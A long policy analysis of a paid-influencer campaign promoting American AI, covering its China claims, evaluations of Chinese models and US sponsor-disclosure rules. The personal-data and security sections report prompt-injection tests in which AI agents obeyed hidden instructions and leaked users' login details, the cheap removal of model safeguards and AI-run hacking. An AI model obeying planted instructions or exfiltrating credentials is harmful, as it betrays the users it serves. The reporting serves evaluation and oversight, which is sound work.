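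Leamer makes the best published case for the network's message, and it is much better than the script. He accepts that the most advanced American models are ahead, but he worries that China could fill world markets with cheaper AI that is "good enough". He argues that most businesses do not need the best model. In his illustrative example, a model with 80 percent of the capability at 20 percent of the cost would win far more customers than a slightly better one at a premium price. He supports closing loopholes in chip export controls, but he says that controls alone cannot make the rest of the world choose American technology. He says the US needs to spread its own models as widely as possible, including open ones that anybody can download and adapt.

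If Leamer is right, price and speed matter more than a small technical lead, so the cost of complying with regulation matters too. That gives the second and fourth claims some support. But he does not say how much compliance adds to the price of a model. New York's RAISE Act, for example, applies to the largest developers, for whom safety procedures are presumably a small expense next to chips and electricity. His argument would be stronger against rules that kept small companies out or restricted open models, and he accuses Anthropic of wanting to restrict open models.

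In the column, Leamer mentions neither children's data nor lost jobs. He describes harm to American companies' share of the world market and to American influence. Perhaps he thought the family harms would not impress readers of The Daily Wire, or perhaps he does not think they are the main danger. Either way, the director's explanation of why China matters has very little in common with the one his group gave to creators.

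He also objects to Anthropic's lobbying for testing and reporting requirements at both the federal and state levels, so a law would not satisfy him merely because it was national. This suggests that the content of the rules bothers the group at least as much as the patchwork of state laws. Near the end, he urges policymakers to examine whose interests are being served, advice that also applies to people watching an ad that doesn't name its sponsor.

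Leading the Future presents its position as popular and moderate. When its first large campaign began, Leamer told CNBC that there was "broad public demand for congressional action" on AI. An article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office gives some support to the claim of moderation. According to the article, Leading the Future and Public First Action, a rival group that Anthropic has donated to, both want some guardrails and see a need to protect children online. They differ most over whether a federal standard should override state laws, though the article does not treat them as complete opposites even on that question.

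Sacha Haworth, who runs The Tech Oversight Project, accuses the industry's super PACs of telling an "outright lie" that families must choose between national security and their privacy, civil rights and children. No creator said this in the known posts, and it isn't in the script. The script instead presents beating China as how a mother protects her children's privacy. The choice Haworth describes appears only at the fifth claim, when state protections disappear.

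Others have used the same premise to make quite different requests. According to Model Republic, right-wing creators promoted an article that described Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's advanced chips to China as a move "to ensure American AI dominance".

### Defending data centers

The argument about China is also made about electricity. The America First Policy Institute's *America First AI Agenda* warns that American companies may soon lack the energy they need to stay ahead, "thus ceding our AI lead to China". The institute, a think tank with close ties to the Trump administration, cites OpenAI, which may well be right but is also one of the companies that would use the electricity.

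Build American AI turned to data centers on 31 August 2026, when it announced a campaign for them in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. According to Axios, its message was that the US should build the infrastructure it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment. *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a sharper statement the group gave to Bloomberg, which said that driving investment away "will cost Americans good-paying jobs, weaken communities and undermine America's ability ...".

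Madson's sentence from April presented investment, jobs and leadership as benefits to come. Here they are things to lose, which is the same change the script made. No foreign rival appears in the quoted statements this time, possibly because competition with China is a poor answer to a resident worried about an electricity bill.

The new message is far more specific than anything the creators posted. The group named Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models and said the campaign would grow as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027. It praised Texas governor Greg Abbott for striking the right balance, although he had recently harshly criticized data centers, told companies to pay for their own infrastructure and paused new grid approvals until an audit was done. Public opinion probably explains the concession. Wilkins cites an August survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which 61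 percent of American adults opposed new data centers in their area, up from about half in March.

The group wants one national law on AI models instead of different state laws, but it offers three states with different data center policies as examples to follow. These positions are less inconsistent than they look, because a data center stands in one place and draws on a particular grid, while a company sells the same model everywhere. Still, if the group believed that state rules in themselves were letting China win the AI race, one would expect it to have complained about Abbott's pause.

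No evidence so far shows that creators took part in the data center campaign. The group told Axios that the money would go towards paid advertising, grassroots engagement, research, press coverage and public education. Paid advertising could include creators, but no report names any, and no brief for such posts has become public.

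## Whether the claims about China hold up

Each of the campaign's three warnings about China, on jobs, personal data and national security, could refer to either of two risks, and the campaign's script doesn't distinguish between them. One is the risk of using a Chinese AI product (product risk), for instance because the company behind an app keeps its users' messages in China. The other is the risk that Americans will suffer if China overtakes the US in AI (race risk).

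Product risks and race risks have different remedies. A parent can avoid a product risk by not installing the app, and a government can restrict the app. Only a race risk is a reason to care how fast American companies build AI. One can tell the two apart by asking whether the harm could still happen if the US stayed ahead of China.

### How far Chinese models trail

China is currently roughly half a year behind the United States in AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, measures the gap by finding which older American model a new Chinese model matches. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, on nine benchmarks and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

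CAISI combined the benchmarks with a method used to score school exams, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities that best fit the results and puts them on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model that month, scored 1,260. That 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task about 14 times as high. The eight-month gap is therefore a large difference in ability: on a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

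The gap depends heavily on the test. On public mathematics and science questions, the two models scored almost the same. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, its model looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it had the results, which limited its ability to pick tests that favored American models. Readers might suspect a US government office of that bias, especially as the Commerce Secretary used an earlier CAISI evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates".

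Other estimates are in the same range. Mahmood (2026), testifying to a House committee for the America First Policy Institute, cited the research group Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. DeepSeek conceded a gap of three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covers a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu. The table gives the gaps in months. For GLM-5.2, each gap is the time between its release and the release of the American model it matched.

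| What was compared | Source of the estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023, on average | Epoch AI, cited by Mahmood | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, cited by CFR | 3 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, all skills | CAISI | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, hacking skills only | CAISI | About 4 months |

Sources disagree on whether the gap between Chinese and American AI is narrowing. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the gap. Two months later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models might leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. One of Z.ai's founders had said early in the year that the gap might be widening.

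### Personal data

Anyone who types into a Chinese company's AI app sends the text to that company. When DeepSeek's app became popular in early 2025, its privacy policy said that the company stored users' data on servers in China. Software that sends requests to a model hosted in China also sends data there. Chinese law requires this data to pass through Chinese infrastructure, according to *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

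Storing user data outside China would offer only limited protection. Remler found that the leading Chinese developers reserve the right to share data within the company and promise to comply with "lawful" government requests for it. Users cannot appeal such a request to an independent court. A 2017 law also requires every Chinese organisation to assist the intelligence services.

Regulators outside the US have acted on some of these concerns. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. In April, South Korea's regulator found that the company had sent users' prompts without consent to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. In June, Berlin's commissioner judged DeepSeek's transfers of data to China unlawful and reported the app to Apple and Google.

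CyberScoop reported that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". The security firm Feroot had found code in DeepSeek's login page that linked to the infrastructure of China Mobile, which the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. This is good evidence that the Chinese authorities could obtain what Americans type into the app, but not that they have done so, though a user would have no way of finding out.

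People who run a Chinese model on their own machines, however, don't have to send anything to its developer. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with suitable computers can download them. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's model, which it ran on cloud servers that it controlled, without using the Chinese companies' own services.

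American companies do the same. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the US, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The House committees investigating this are critical of Chinese AI, but they accepted that hosting a model in the US substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

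Customers may not know which arrangement they are using. Anysphere, an American company, built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on a model from China's Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only because an independent developer identified it. But for the script, what matters is who operates the servers. A Chinese model on an American server can be safer for a family's messages than a weaker Chinese model in a Chinese app.

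A model that runs locally can still be unsafe. For NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, testers built agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as handling email, and fed them hidden malicious instructions. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those using leading American models. Some of them sent out the user's login details. This endangers privacy, but the stolen data would go to whoever wrote the instructions, who could be a criminal in any country.

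It is also less general than people often suggest. Remler was still citing the figure of 12 in June 2026 as a sign of the threat from Chinese systems. A month later, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none worked. Custom-made attacks, however, succeeded against GLM-5.2 sooner than against the American models.

None of these risks depends on China being ahead. DeepSeek collected Americans' data in 2025 with models that CAISI found inferior to American ones in performance, cost and security. Chinese state hackers don't need a chatbot to break into networks. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, described long-running Chinese break-ins to critical networks around the world. These overlapped with the break-ins of Salt Typhoon, a group that had got into American phone companies. In August 2026 the NSA (2026) joined a warning about another China-linked group,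 active since 2018, that targets military and critical infrastructure.

The popularity of Chinese models has not followed their quality very closely. This weakens a reasonable defense of the script, which is that if China had the best AI, more Americans would use Chinese apps and China would collect more data. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but CAISI reported that it had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's older R1 had in the month after its own release. The comparison is loose because these are downloads of weights, not apps. Price, publicity and habit seem to matter at least as much as having the best model, and an American lead would not stop a family from installing a Chinese app.

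The claim that China would get "personal data from me and my kids" by winning the race is therefore unsupported as worded. A warning to parents to keep family information out of apps run by Chinese companies would have been well supported and more useful.

### Jobs

The script does not explain how Americans would lose jobs if China took the lead in AI. A fairly sensible mechanism would be that customers at home and abroad switch to Chinese models, so American developers lose sales and find it harder to raise money. They and their suppliers would then build fewer data centers and employ fewer people.

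The first step has begun. The food delivery company DoorDash told investigators that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operations. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the Select Committee on China, found that the US lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance businesses want. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, similarly thinks the American bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones.

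DeepSeek's price advantage is recent and uneven. In September 2025 CAISI found that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best model for 35 percent less. By the following spring, DeepSeek's new model was cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

The later steps are much weaker. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had not paid any Chinese developer. When Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, an American AI company may lose a sale, but the engineers, the servers and the savings remain in the US, and no job has gone to China. Chinese developers also don't yet earn enough to finance a large transfer of work. According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, though it has doubled every year since 2022.

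A better argument is that Chinese developers can change their terms once customers depend on their models. The House committees say that these developers sustain heavy losses with the help of state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committees compare this with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress had to create a $5 billion programme to remove it. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that China was using state policy and capital to kill competition.

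If that strategy worked, American AI companies could lose jobs. It is less clear how dependent customers are on Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that one Chinese model, embedded in a larger system, would take six months to replace, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. According to Montgomery, China gives away cheap models because it is more limited at the frontier, where American companies dominate. If that is right, the threat to jobs comes from China being behind, and a larger American lead at the frontier would not obviously remove it.

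There appears to be no estimate of how many American jobs would be lost if China took the lead in AI. None of the five main findings in the House investigation concerns employment. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) gives a rough idea of what is at stake. It reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its trend. Many of those jobs would be at risk if investment in American AI collapsed. But Goldman was not estimating the effect of Chinese competition, and construction jobs end when the data centers are finished. American companies would also still need data centers to run Chinese models.

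The same article gives Goldman's count of layoffs that companies attributed to AI, which is 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. That is a small fraction of the well over a million people American employers normally lay off or discharge each month for all reasons. However, there are no documented cases of Americans losing jobs because of a Chinese lead in AI.

The count is only a rough measure because it relies on what employers said. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI, and another may replace staff with software and never mention it. The count also leaves out people whom companies would have hired if not for AI, and it does not subtract the jobs that AI created. It does not distinguish American models from Chinese ones, so it cannot show what would have happened if either country had been further ahead.

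Airbnb shows why that distinction may matter little to workers. Another of its Qwen models summarizes about 250,000 customer support cases and calls each day, and customer service is one of the fields where Goldman sees AI holding down employment. If the software lets Airbnb manage with fewer support staff, a machine in the US will be doing their work. An American model that did the task equally well would have the same effect.

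The claim about jobs is unsupported as worded. Subsidised Chinese models could plausibly take business from American AI companies, so their employees have some reason to worry. But the script was for a general audience of parents, and most parents' jobs are more exposed to their own employer's use of AI than to China's.

### National security

As the SM4 staffer described it, the security message claimed both that China's progress endangers Americans and that the US must beat China. The first claim could be true even if China never caught up, and the evidence for it is much better than the evidence for the claims about data and jobs.

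The Chinese military is buying these models. According to IANS, the House committees found a tender from July 2026 for a cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and a separate project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. Remler describes procurement records that show that the military is increasingly using Alibaba's and DeepSeek's systems and that some units use them for intelligence work. Beihang University, a research partner of the military, has filed patents for using DeepSeek to improve drone swarms' decisions.

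Remler judges the models good enough for analysis and planning but not mature enough for wider use. They use too much power for the small computers on weapons, respond too slowly over a network, and work poorly when signals are jammed or sensors are damaged. He expects engineers to solve much of this. As an example of what such systems can already do, he cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude models for targeting in Iran in 2026, in a campaign that struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours.

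#### Hacking

Cyberattacks are the more immediate danger, and tests have measured how well models can build them. In one test, ExploitBench, a model is given a version of the Chrome browser's code engine with a known flaw and must build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 percent across 41 such flaws in July 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, scored 57 percent.

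Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out that month and did better than GLM-5.2, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still placed it well behind the best American models. It failed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 cases, while the leading models managed it in 20 on average. The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5.

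Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which its average score doesn't show. The two testing institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself, if someone told it to and gave it a way into the network. A real company would probably be harder to break into, because the simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But an attacker can try many companies and get into the ones that are careless about security.

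In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The House committees report that an American developer then found Z.ai's newest model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks, though as a competitor the developer has an interest in such a finding. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, also identified the model as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

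The capability tests understate the danger in one respect. CAISI switched off the filters that American companies put around their models, to measure the models' full ability. A criminal who pays for the public version of an American model has to contend with those filters, but can use the full ability of a Chinese open-weight model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building an attack, and the House committees say that anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model for a few thousand dollars.

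Remler builds a strong case for concern from this. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and American defenders cannot watch what an attacker does with them or cut off access. Russia, Iran, North Korea and ordinary criminals can use them as easily as China can. The House committees point to South Korea, where attackers breached several large banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. Public reports said the attackers used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. This suggests that the danger is no longer confined to tests, though it does not make the Chinese government responsible for the attacks.

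#### Censorship

Chinese models also repeat some of their government's political positions. CAISI asks them about China's history, politics and foreign relations, and counts how many of the Communist Party's talking points appear in the answers. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers included about 26 percent of them in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. For American models, Remler gives a range of 1.4 to 3.6 percent. CAISI ran the weights itself, so the bias is in the model wherever it runs.

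Remler says the models are becoming more aligned with the party with each generation, but the evidence for a trend is thin. It comes mainly from two versions of DeepSeek's R1, released four months apart, whose score in English rose from 0.9 to 15.9 percent. Kimi K2 Thinking came later and was less censored in English than the second R1, although CAISI had changed its questions by then and warned against comparing the scores directly. The censorship might mislead a student writing about Tiananmen Square, but an American asking for a recipe won't notice it.

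#### Whether an American lead would help

Remler is as worried about Chinese AI as anyone cited here, but he objects to describing the problem as a race. A Chinese system that can run a cyberattack on its own threatens Americans whether or not an American system is better. He would rather ask what Chinese systems can do than how they rank, because he thinks policy based on rankings makes people complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

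There are other reasons to doubt that racing would bring much safety. Remler himself mentions a largely automated hacking campaign, probably Chinese, that ran on Anthropic's Claude, so the attackers were using the leading country's technology. US agencies have also accused six Chinese companies of drawing billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, out of American models since 2024 to train their own, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). If Chinese developers can copy much of each new American model within months, faster American progress also speeds up Chinese progress.

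The American lead is still worth having. Military strength is relative, and in a war over Taiwan it would matter which side had the better systems for intelligence and planning. In cyber defence, a four-month lead gives American companies four months to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them with an open Chinese model, though its value depends on defenders using that time. The House committees are worried because the interval is shrinking.

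How a country keeps its lead also matters. Remler says export controls on chips limit what Chinese developers can train, and cites an estimate that without imports of advanced chips China would have less than a tenth of American computing capacity. His recommendations include prompt government testing of Chinese models and security standards for the cloud companies that host them. The House committees want buyers to know which models are inside a product, and Chinese models to be kept out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure. These measures would add rules for companies, including American ones, so they lend little support to the idea that lighter regulation at home is the answer to China.

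The evidence partly supports the security claim. China's progress in AI poses a serious risk to Americans, above all through hacking, and a US lead would reduce some of that risk. But much of it already exists even though China is still months behind, and it would remain if the US won the AI race.

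## What viewers were told about the sponsor and what the rules require

Melissa Strahle, Megan Linke and Uche Madson all labelled their April posts as ads but didn't name Build American AI. The Tech Oversight Project wrongly called the posts "undisclosed influencer ads" in the same statement in which it reprinted WIRED's finding that Linke and Madson had labelled theirs. Its other complaint, that Build American AI ran ads "without disclosing the source", is accurate.

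Nobody has reported whether the nonprofit or its agency, SM4, told creators to add the label or to leave out the name. All three handled it the same way, so it's quite possible they were told to, but creators may also write "ad" out of habit and add nothing else.

An ad label is enough on most sponsored posts because viewers can work out the sponsor from the product. If a creator holds up a bottle of detergent in a video marked "ad", the detergent company presumably paid. The April posts offered no such clue. A follower who saw the label and heard that AI helps Linke stay organised would most likely guess that a company such as OpenAI or Google was advertising a chatbot, and would have little reason to think of a group that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. An ad label on a political message can therefore mislead people slightly, because it makes the message look like ordinary marketing.

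Naming the sponsor would have helped viewers only somewhat, because "Build American AI" sounds more like a slogan than a lobbying group. Viewers who looked it up could have found the super PAC behind it, though not the nonprofit's own donors.

### The Federal Trade Commission and commercial endorsements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general US ban on deceptive advertising, and its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how the ban applies to paid praise. The guides define an endorsement as a promotional message for a product that people are likely to take as the speaker's own opinion. The speaker must disclose a connection with the seller, in a way that is hard to miss, if it might affect how much people trust the endorsement and a significant minority of the audience doesn't expect it. The guides don't have the force of law,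 but the FTC can bring a case under the statute they interpret.

A paid post on a motherhood account easily meets the conditions about trust and surprise, but whether anyone was selling a product is less clear.

The FTC defines "product" broadly enough to include a company or a whole industry, so praise for American AI can fall under the rules even if it names no app. FTC staff have also objected to posts much like these. The FTC says that in November 2023 they sent warning letters to two trade associations, the American Beverage Association and the Canadian Sugar Institute, and to 12 dieticians and other health creators whom the associations had apparently hired. The posts defended the sweetener aspartame or encouraged people to eat sugary products. MediaPost's *FTC Warns Influencers, Trade Groups Over Aspartame Ads* reports that one of the dieticians, Steph Grasso, had called the World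 Health Organization's recommendations on aspartame "clickbait based on low quality science". FTC staff treated her videos as advertising even though she was arguing about public health.

The letters are also the best guide to whether an ad label is enough. Grasso had used both "#ad" and the platforms' paid partnership label. The staff objected that viewers could easily miss them and that the partnership label did not identify the sponsor. Another dietician, Leslie Bonci, had written "#client", which the FTC (2023) called "ambiguous and inadequate". Some of the dieticians named their sponsor as "ameribev", but the staff worried that many viewers would not know what that was. The law firm Kelley Drye concluded in *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Companies and Influencers Over Disclosures in Posts* that viewers should be able to see who sponsored a post, not just that it was sponsored.

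By that standard, the April labels were inadequate. Even "paid for by Build American AI" might have drawn the same objection as "ameribev". However, the letters were only staff warnings, which mentioned penalties of up to $50,120 per violation for future failures but imposed none. Samuel Levine, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told The Examination that he expected other industries to take notice.

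The comparison with the beverage association is weakest in one respect, which is that Build American AI sells nothing. The association's members sell drinks, and Levine objected to trade groups that hire creators to "tout its members' products". Build American AI has no known members and is seeking a law. Its few traceable donors have money in AI companies, but a donor's financial interest does not make every message a sales pitch. If it did, most business lobbying would count as advertising. US courts usually treat speech as commercial when it proposes a transaction, and Madson's video did not offer viewers anything to buy.

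In a one-sentence answer on the FTC's question-and-answer page, agency staff state that the FTC lacks jurisdiction over political advertisements. The answer does not define "political", so it is unclear whether the term covers the April posts, which mentioned no candidate, party or bill.

Madson's line about investing in American AI so that the country leads in innovation and jobs is about national policy, so it seems closest to political speech. Linke's and Strahle's posts are harder to classify because both told followers that AI helped them in daily life, which is the sort of personal recommendation the FTC's rules were made for. If the FTC treated those two posts as commercial, it could require truthful claims as well as a visible sponsor, since an endorser who claims to use a product must really use it. The rules could therefore plausibly cover those two posts but not Madson's, although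 all three had the same sponsor.

SM4 and Build American AI would face more risk from such a case than the creators would. Under the guides, an agency may be liable when it hires and directs endorsers who fail to make the necessary disclosures, and FTC staff say they usually focus on advertisers and agencies. There is no sign that the FTC has looked at any of the posts.

The warnings about China that SM4 later pitched would raise a further complication because they criticised a rival. The FTC does not class paid criticism of a competitor as an "endorsement", but can still treat it as deceptive. Its staff say, for example, that a skincare creator who has a deal with one brand should disclose it when criticising another. An FTC lawyer could apply the same reasoning to a creator paid to praise American AI and disparage Chinese AI, but would first have to show that "Team USA" was a commercial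 message, which would be hard.

### Election law, federal and state

In 2023, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) considered requiring more disclosure of payments to creators but settled on much less. According to a 2024 Washington Post article reprinted by The Nightly, a campaign has to disclose when it pays a social media company to show a creator's post to more people, but neither the campaign nor the creator has to tell viewers when the campaign pays the creator to make the post.

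This distinction made more sense when most online political advertising went through the platforms' own ad systems, but it makes little sense to a viewer, who sees the same video either way. Ellen Weintraub, then a Democratic commissioner, complained that creators had to disclose being paid to praise toothpaste but not being paid to praise a candidate.

The April posts were outside the FEC's rules for two separate reasons. The money went to creators, with no report that anyone paid Instagram to promote the videos, and the videos had nothing to do with an election. The change Weintraub wanted would have covered only creators who endorse candidates, so Build American AI's creators still would not have had to name the group.

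State disclosure laws do not cover the campaign's posts. Only four states require creators to disclose paid political messages, and their rules apply to state and local races, according to *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer. California passed its law in 2023. Net Influencer reports that Texas adopted a rule in June 2024 that covers payments above $100. Madson lives in Virginia, but a creator's state makes no difference when the post is about a national industry rather than a state or local race.

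### TikTok and Instagram

TikTok's rules are the strictest, and they may have made disclosure less common. The company has banned political advertising since 2019, and its terms also bar "creators being compensated for making branded political content". In 2022 the Columbia Journalism Review described the ban as also covering "cause-based" advertising, which would include much issue advocacy.

All three identified posts from the first phase were on Instagram, so TikTok's ban did not affect them. The ban matters more for the second phase, because the offer WIRED reported was for a TikTok video. If TikTok's moderators consider a warning about China political, SM4 was offering creators $5,000 for a video that would break the platform's rules. Honest labelling would also have made the video easier for TikTok to find and remove.

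That discourages disclosure, and people in the business respond to it. Ryan Davis, a founder of the agency People First, told The Washington Post that its creators had disclosed about 97 percent of their political posts and that TikTok was the exception. The figure comes from the agency itself, but the admission about TikTok is more credible because it is unflattering. Sander Jennings, a creator in Florida who took $22,000 from Katie Porter's campaign for governor of California, said that he and the campaign had agreed to put the disclosure in TikTok's comments because the site removes paid political posts.

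Instagram's paid partnership label lets a creator identify the sponsor, but the FTC's letter to Grasso shows that a label can appear without a sponsor's name. If Linke or Madson used Instagram's label, they must have left the sponsor's name out. Some creators avoid such tools because they can set off the platforms' automated checks for political ads, according to CADE's summary of the Center for Democracy and Technology's 2025 study *Architects of Online Influence*. Many creators disclose sponsorship through hashtags or in the text of a post. Followers can read these disclosures, but the platforms' searchable libraries of sponsored posts don't capture every paid political post.

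Instagram's owner, Meta, has separate rules for political ads, which apply only to ads that someone pays Meta to show. In 2018 it began to require a "paid for by" line on US ads about elections and certain public issues, including the economy and foreign policy. Madson's remark about investment and jobs could well count as an economic message, and the later script about China as foreign policy. If Build American AI had paid Instagram to show Madson's video to more people, it might have had to put its name on the video. As far as anyone knows, it paid only for Madson to post the video to her own followers.

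### Whether Takano's bill would have made a difference

On 2 June 2026, a month after WIRED's article, Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would require creators to disclose political payments. He was concerned with the California governor's race and did not mention AI companies in his office's announcement, *Rep. Takano Introduces Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimer (PAID) Act* (2026).

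Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers Act* (2026), whenever "a political committee makes a disbursement" to finance someone's online post, the post must state clearly that the committee paid for it. In a video, the statement has to be legible to an average viewer, so on-screen text would do. That should suit Braeden Sorbo, a conservative creator with more than 2 million TikTok followers, who supported disclaimers in NOTUS's *Influencers Embrace Push to Add Disclaimers on Paid Political Content* but complained that spoken ones "can ruin the flow of a video".

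The bill's disclosure requirement depends entirely on who pays for a post, which need not mention a candidate. If the super PAC Leading the Future had hired Madson to say the same thing, her post would have had to name Leading the Future. Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit and does not report to the FEC as a political committee, so it could pay for the same words without any disclosure. NOTUS confirms that the bill leaves out 501(c)(4)s. It says the bill also leaves out super PACs funded by dark money, but that is hard to reconcile with the text, because a super PAC is a political committee whoever funds it.

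Leading the Future could probably avoid the requirement by giving money to its nonprofit, as it did in October 2025, provided it did not set the money aside for posts. Another weakness is that the bill requires a committee to notify "the person to whom the disbursement is made" that a disclosure is necessary. In a campaign like this one, that person is the agency, and the bill does not require the agency to tell the creator. Takano admitted to the Times that campaigns often hide payments under layers of vendors.

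He also told NOTUS that he wanted to address "the (c)(4) issue" by amending the bill or writing another. Adam Schiff introduced the Senate version, the *Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), in July, but it is also restricted to political committees and so doesn't address the issue. Schiff's office (2026) lists Common Cause and Public Citizen among the bill's supporters. The bill had not received a vote by early August, when Fortune (2026) reported that outside groups were again pressing the FEC to write its own rule.

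Two other proposals might go further. Semafor's *Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers* mentions a bill from Senator Sheldon Whitehouse that would require creators to disclose paid political speech. Whether it covered a post like Madson's would depend on how it defined "political". The U.S. House of Representatives' *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026) is aimed at corporations, labour unions, super PACs "and other entities", which is broad enough to include a nonprofit. But its full name refers to "spending in elections", so it may well not cover a video about the importance of American AI.

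To reach the April posts, a law would have to cover both nonprofits and messages that don't refer to a candidate. Congress could add nonprofits fairly easily by changing a definition, but covering messages that don't refer to a candidate is much more likely to conflict with the First Amendment.

### The free speech objection

When the FEC considered the question in 2023, conservative and libertarian groups argued that new rules for creators could restrict free speech online. Sean Cooksey, then the commission's Republican chair, told The Washington Post that political speech "is entitled to a higher level of protection" than commercial speech. He also thought regulating creators was impractical and would lead the agency to micromanage campaigns.

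He is right about the law in general, since judges give the government more room to regulate toothpaste ads than political opinions. Weintraub's comparison works well as a point about fairness, but it does not settle what the Constitution allows. Anonymous political writing also has a long tradition in the United States. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law under which officials had fined Margaret McIntyre for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Her leaflets, like the April posts, did not concern a candidate.

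Requiring people to name a sponsor, however, does not stop them from speaking. Citizens United, one of the groups that opposed new FEC rules, won its 2010 case against limits on political spending, but eight of the nine justices in that case upheld the requirement that the group's ads carry a disclaimer. The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, gave the FEC the main argument for disclosure: "Voters deserve to know who is seeking to influence them". But the ads in the Citizens United case concerned a presidential candidate, and the court relied on what voters need to know before an election. It is much less certain that judges would accept the same requirement for a video about AI and jobs in a month with no federal election.

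McIntyre's case differs from the creators' in a way that seems important. She hid her name while giving her own opinion, whereas a creator shows her face but hides, or at least omits, the name of the person paying her. Followers are relying on someone they feel they know, rather than judging a stranger's argument as readers of an unsigned leaflet do, and a payment is relevant to how far they should rely on her. A rule limited to paid posts would leave creators free to say whatever they liked about AI in unpaid ones.

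Some creators argue that payment doesn't matter if they mean what they say. Michael Mezzatesta, who posts about the climate, told The Washington Post that he did not always disclose political payments and that it depended partly on whether he would have posted the same thing anyway. Josh Greene, a left-wing creator with nearly 800,000 followers, told the Times that he took money only from candidates he would support regardless. Followers can't check that assurance if they don't know about the payment, even if it is sincere. FTC staff address the same argument in the case of a hunting enthusiast who receives free knives and insists that they don't affect his reviews. They advise him to disclose the gifts anyway, because his viewers might disagree.

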